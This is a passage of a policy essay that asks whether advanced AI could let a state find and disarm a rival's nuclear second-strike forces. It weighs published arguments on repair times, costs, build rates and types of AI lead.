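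The attacker can then look for a new weakness. If it makes a breakthrough every two years and each repair takes six months, the rival is exposed a quarter of the time. If it makes one every six months, the rival is always exposed. But a disarming strike requires every part of the rival's force to be exposed at once. If the rival's submarines and mobile launchers were each independently exposed a quarter of the time, both would be exposed at the same time about 6 percent of the time.

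### The case that repairs come too late

The boldest claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In Goldstein and Salib's summary, he claims that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why a small lead might be enough. If AI improved explosively, systems about as capable as people could be followed within a few months by far more capable ones. If research moved ten times as fast as it does today, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace.

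Factories would still have to build the drones, and making a billion in a year means making about 32 every second. Phone makers already produce more than a billion phones a year, so the number isn't absurd, but that industry took decades to build.

In Pimpale's scenario, set between 2032 and 2038, AI works around the clock and does nearly all routine office work and most programming. The scenario does not assume superintelligence. A country with a large enough lead would need another two to five years before it could disarm its rivals. Its lead might grow in the meantime, because better AI would help it develop the next generation. Pimpale expects the leader to defeat countermeasures faster than its rivals could invent them.

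Other writers on AI argue that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily. Past advances in missiles came slowly enough for each side to protect itself before the other could exploit them. A state with its own advanced AI could use a few years' delay to build better protection, but a state without it would fall further behind every year.

Much of the case depends on cost. Pimpale gives the example of a $1 million nuclear missile and a $10 million interceptor, where every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the other side would have to spend only ten cents for each dollar spent on missiles.

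That reversal requires a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall for military hardware by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and make the two sides' costs equal. The example also assumes one interceptor per missile and a rival whose own costs never fall. If the defence fired four $100,000 interceptors at each missile, and the rival's less advanced AI cut the missile's price to $200,000, the defence would spend twice as much as the rival.

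Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much AI might cut costs. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and finance, legal work and other administration take 21 to 22 percent. Production and delivery take the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would still be about a third to a half of their present level. Cutting total costs a hundredfold would also require cutting production and delivery costs by 97 or 98 percent.

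Pimpale replies that the parts these companies buy also involve a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, spread over few units. Large savings are therefore plausible, but many would come from making far more units, which requires factories.

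### The case that repairs keep up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, expect second-strike forces to survive because repairs are generally easier than attacks. A defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to hang netting over a road or build decoys. The attacker has to defeat every type of launcher at once, without a rehearsal. But they make an exception for AI that goes from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months, a jump that Lalwani said "could really change the calculus".

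Goldstein and Salib are less confident and grant that Aschenbrenner could be right. They point out that nuclear weapons are not networked and can work with 1950s technology, which gives AI fewer ways to interfere. They also expect threatened states to respond, for example with systems that would launch automatically unless someone kept cancelling the launch. They think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to assume it can do anything.

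In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI could not guarantee a successful disarming strike. The strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together, so AI could not reliably estimate its chances. Even a brilliant weapon design would need factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another, and armed forces would have to make thousands more to put the weapon into use. This argument assumes that people would keep making those decisions, but a government that trusted AI with many of them could move much faster.

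Fearon relays a suggestion that missile submarines could hide in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai if AI made them easy to find in the oceans. Enemy submarines couldn't follow them there. But lakes are much smaller than oceans, so an attacker would need fewer warheads to blanket one. Lake Superior would take roughly 2,400 one-megaton warheads, and Lake Qinghai in western China only about 130. Qinghai is also little more than 30 metres deep, which would barely cover a large submarine. Hiding submarines in lakes would therefore suit the United States much better than China, which has more reason to need the option.

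In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) thinks AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, can now track moving targets that could once hide. But he expects no technical advantage to last very long, because rivals copy it or find something better.

### Fear before the capability exists

In 2017 RAND held three workshops for specialists in AI and nuclear security. At one, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could learn to track and target a rival's retaliatory forces. A second group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because most machine learning is easy to fool. Geist and Lohn's report on the workshops, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), concluded that such a system could be destabilizing if rivals believed it worked, even if it didn't.

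They added that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than a working one. One likely reason is that a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a motive to act while it still can. Their main example of an early reaction is Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, which Russian television revealed in 2015. American interceptors could have stopped at most a small fraction of Russia's missiles at the time, and this is still true.

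Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why such misjudgements are likely. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can measure an AI system's abilities only imprecisely. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each believe it was ahead. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

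Fear also makes a state start its repairs earlier, which lowers *N* in the formula and makes a successful disarming strike less likely. But a frightened state may choose a quick, risky repair, such as launch on warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related point that states confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI in nuclear systems.

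In the Kreps collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether slower AI progress would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Brundage thinks haste makes accidents and war more likely.

### What slows the attacker

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a project gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

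1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with four years of design, software and paperwork and six years of experiments, construction, testing and training. AI that did the first part ten times as fast would shorten the programme to 6.4 years. Infinitely fast AI would shorten it only to six. If AI also halved the remaining six years, by replacing some experiments with simulation and organizing factories better, the programme would take 3.4 years. Pimpale's estimate of two to five years therefore depends on speeding up the physical work too.

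The next table shows how fast states and companies have built some of the main systems. The first entry comes from *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), which warns that such long programmes might make it impossible to keep ahead of a rival that had used AI to speed up its research.

| System | Pace | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| First American Columbia-class missile submarine | Begun in 2020, due in 2031 | Defender |
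| China's 320 newest missile silos | Begun in 2020, with over 100 reported loaded and work continuing about six years later | Defender |
| Starlink communication satellites | From about 5,800 in April 2024 to over 10,000 in 2026 | Attacker, if the factories made radar satellites instead |
| American orbital interceptors | Ordered in January 2025, with flight tests due to begin in 2027 | Attacker |

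Industry can build satellites much faster than submarines, so the comparison looks bad for the defender. But it leaves out the defender's quickest repairs. In days or months, the defender can send more of its existing submarines to sea, move its launchers or set out decoys.

Starlink has grown by roughly 2,000 working satellites a year. At that pace, deploying 5,000 radar satellites would take two and a half years, but the 100,000 interceptors Pimpale imagines would take 50 years. Finishing them in four years would mean building 25,000 a year. If each weighed a tonne, launching them would take about 250 flights a year of a rocket that carried 100 tonnes, or nearly five a week.

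Armed forces also have to test new equipment, train crews and rewrite their plans. Winter-Levy expects these steps to lag well behind the technology, especially when a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. American planners in the early 1960s were too slow to exploit the Soviet Union's temporary weakness in missiles.

So far, AI has sped up software work much more than hardware production. The strongest models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is ahead of Pimpale's forecast that AI would handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. Rendall and colleagues think AI's large role in developing new AI may be an early stage of self-reinforcing progress. AI hacking ability has also improved faster than expected. The construction of submarines, silos and interceptors has not yet sped up comparably.

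### Four kinds of AI lead

How long a state stays exposed depends on what kind of lead its rival has. The table applies the earlier formula to four situations, using invented but plausible times in years.

| Situation | Attacker is ready after | Rival notices after | Repairs take | Rival is exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals with similar AI | 4 | 1 | 2 | Never |
| Hidden lead in analysing existing data | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
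| Visible industrial lead | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | Never |
| Very rapid self-improvement | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

### Rivals with similar AI

A small lead is hard to turn into a disarming strike, because the rival soon has the same tools. Suppose China is seven months behind and the United States needs two years to prepare such a strike. For the last 17 of those 24 months, China would have AI as good as the system the United States started with, and could use it to design decoys and search its own networks for flaws. The gap may be even smaller, since Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. But American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be wider than his estimate.

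Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether any single step in AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. An attacker might need to be many steps ahead, and such a lead is hard to keep if rivals can steal the technology. The paper reports that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, while stopping a determined state requires the highest. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation.

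Sabotage can also keep the gap small. In 2024 an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' AI training for months, and Pimpale thinks a state could sabotage a rival more effectively. He estimates that several kinds of cyber attack together might delay a leader by several months, which is useful against a small lead but not against one of several years. A saboteur who was discovered would also lose access that could have been used to steal the model.

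If the United States and China have similar AI, each government can test the other's public models but cannot see its secret military ones. Cheap countermeasures should usually be enough to protect each side's nuclear forces. The two sides may still face unequal danger because their forces and sensors differ. For example, better image analysis in both countries would threaten China's forces more than America's, since China has land-based mobile missile launchers and the United States does not.

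### A hidden lead in analysing existing data

Winter-Levy pointed out that a state could greatly improve its analysis of intelligence it already collects without its rival noticing. The improvement would involve no new satellites or ships for the rival to detect. American satellites and listening posts probably gather far more than human analysts can study. A better model could go through years of images and intercepted signals and find the tunnels where crews hide their launchers or the routes they prefer. It could also find patterns in old sonar recordings.

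A lead in analyzing sensor data is the kind that AI progress in 2026 makes most plausible, because it requires mainly software. But a model cannot recover what the sensors never recorded, such as a launcher's movements between satellite passes or a submarine too quiet for any microphone. The attacker would gain most against forces that follow regular habits, and much less against a force that had already dispersed and changed its routines.

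The rival might learn of the lead only from a spy, as the Soviet Union did with submarine tracking, from a leak, or from an unexplained American success in a conventional war. So the rival could stay exposed for a long time even if the repair was easy.

A careful state can protect itself without knowing whether anyone has found a weakness. Suppose it changes its hiding places and routes every six months, and the attacker's model needs two months to learn the new pattern. The attacker would lack current information a third of the time and would not know when the next change was coming. Such changes cost little compared with new missiles. But they work only if crews abandon their old habits completely. If the new routes ran through the same few tunnels, the attacker could still predict much of the pattern.

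### A visible industrial lead

A state that wanted to fill a sea with drones or put thousands of interceptors into orbit could not hide the work. Pimpale admits that comparable projects have provoked responses from rivals. While the interceptors were going up, a rival could dig more silos, as China has done since 2020 without advanced AI. It could also add decoys and redesign its missiles.

But a rival can see hardware without knowing what it is for. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise nuclear weapons in orbit as a data centre, or secretly turn Starlink into a network of radar satellites. Converting satellites already in orbit would be hard, since radar needs much more power. It would be easier to build radar into new satellites and let the rival mistake them for communication satellites.

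The attacker can also choose whether to build up in secret. Pimpale argues that a secret build-up leaves the rival less time for countermeasures but is useful only if the attacker goes to war, and one spy could ruin it. An open build-up might make the rival give in without a fight, but it would also give the rival years to respond.

Cheap countermeasures should therefore be enough at first. They would remain enough as long as the rival could add missiles for less than the leader spends on stopping them, which it easily could at present prices. If the leader's costs kept falling and the rival's did not, the rival would eventually run out of money. It would probably see this coming several years ahead, which would give it time to negotiate but also time to consider a preventive attack.

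### Very rapid self-improvement

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times today's pace, a submarine that took 11 years to build would enter service after more than a century's worth of research, so its designers could hardly predict what detection methods it would have to evade.

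The leading company's staff and government would know that their systems were improving quickly, but at first a rival might see only heavier use of data centres and a sudden silence about new results. By the time new weapons appeared, the leader could be several generations ahead. An attacker is most likely to stay ahead of lasting repairs in this situation.

Temporary repairs might still be enough. If the rival noticed the threat after six months and dispersed its forces within another three, it would be ready before an attacker that needed a full year. Forces cannot stay dispersed indefinitely, but the attacker would also need time for manufacturing, launches and training before it could use its discoveries. Superhuman AI might shorten those steps by an amount nobody can now estimate, so past building times are a weak guide.

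A rival that expected to lose might attack the data centres instead. Pimpale thinks this would probably come too late, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one. It would also be very dangerous, because many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and missiles aimed at them could look like an attempt to kill the president.

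As a last resort, a state could build a weapon that never has to reach its enemy. Goldstein and Salib describe a threat to explode a hidden stockpile at home and risk a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. Pimpale considers bombs designed to produce extra fallout, some of which the wind would carry to the attacker. Most of the fallout would land near the explosion and kill the state's own people, while deaths in a distant enemy country might range from tens of thousands to millions. The bombs would be large and fixed in place, so a first strike might destroy them too. Such threats cost little, but few governments could make them believable.

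### Other nuclear states

An attacker must also keep enough warheads to deter the nuclear states it is not attacking. Striking China's newest silos and its mobile launchers would take at least 1,640 warheads, leaving the United States at most about 130 deployed warheads to deter Russia. It could load stored warheads first, but Russia would probably notice. Attacking both countries at once would be harder still. If the United States had a 95 percent chance of disarming each, and the risks were independent, its chance of disarming both would be about 90 percent.

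If China took the lead, it would need almost two-thirds of its stockpile to aim one warhead at each of the 400 American silos. If 5 percent of those attacks failed, 20 American missiles would survive. Britain and France have also promised through NATO to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves. Pimpale doubts that anyone can predict whether they would keep that promise against China, but Chinese planners would have to find and destroy British and French submarines or accept the risk of retaliation.

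These states may not fall as far behind as some forecasts assume. Pimpale expects Russia to rely on downloadable models several years behind the best, but the Chinese models now available to it are only months behind the best models on public sale. Russia would still need enough chips to run them on a large scale. It would also have reason to start repairs before anyone threatened it directly, because radar satellites built to track Chinese launchers would pass over Russia, India and Pakistan too.
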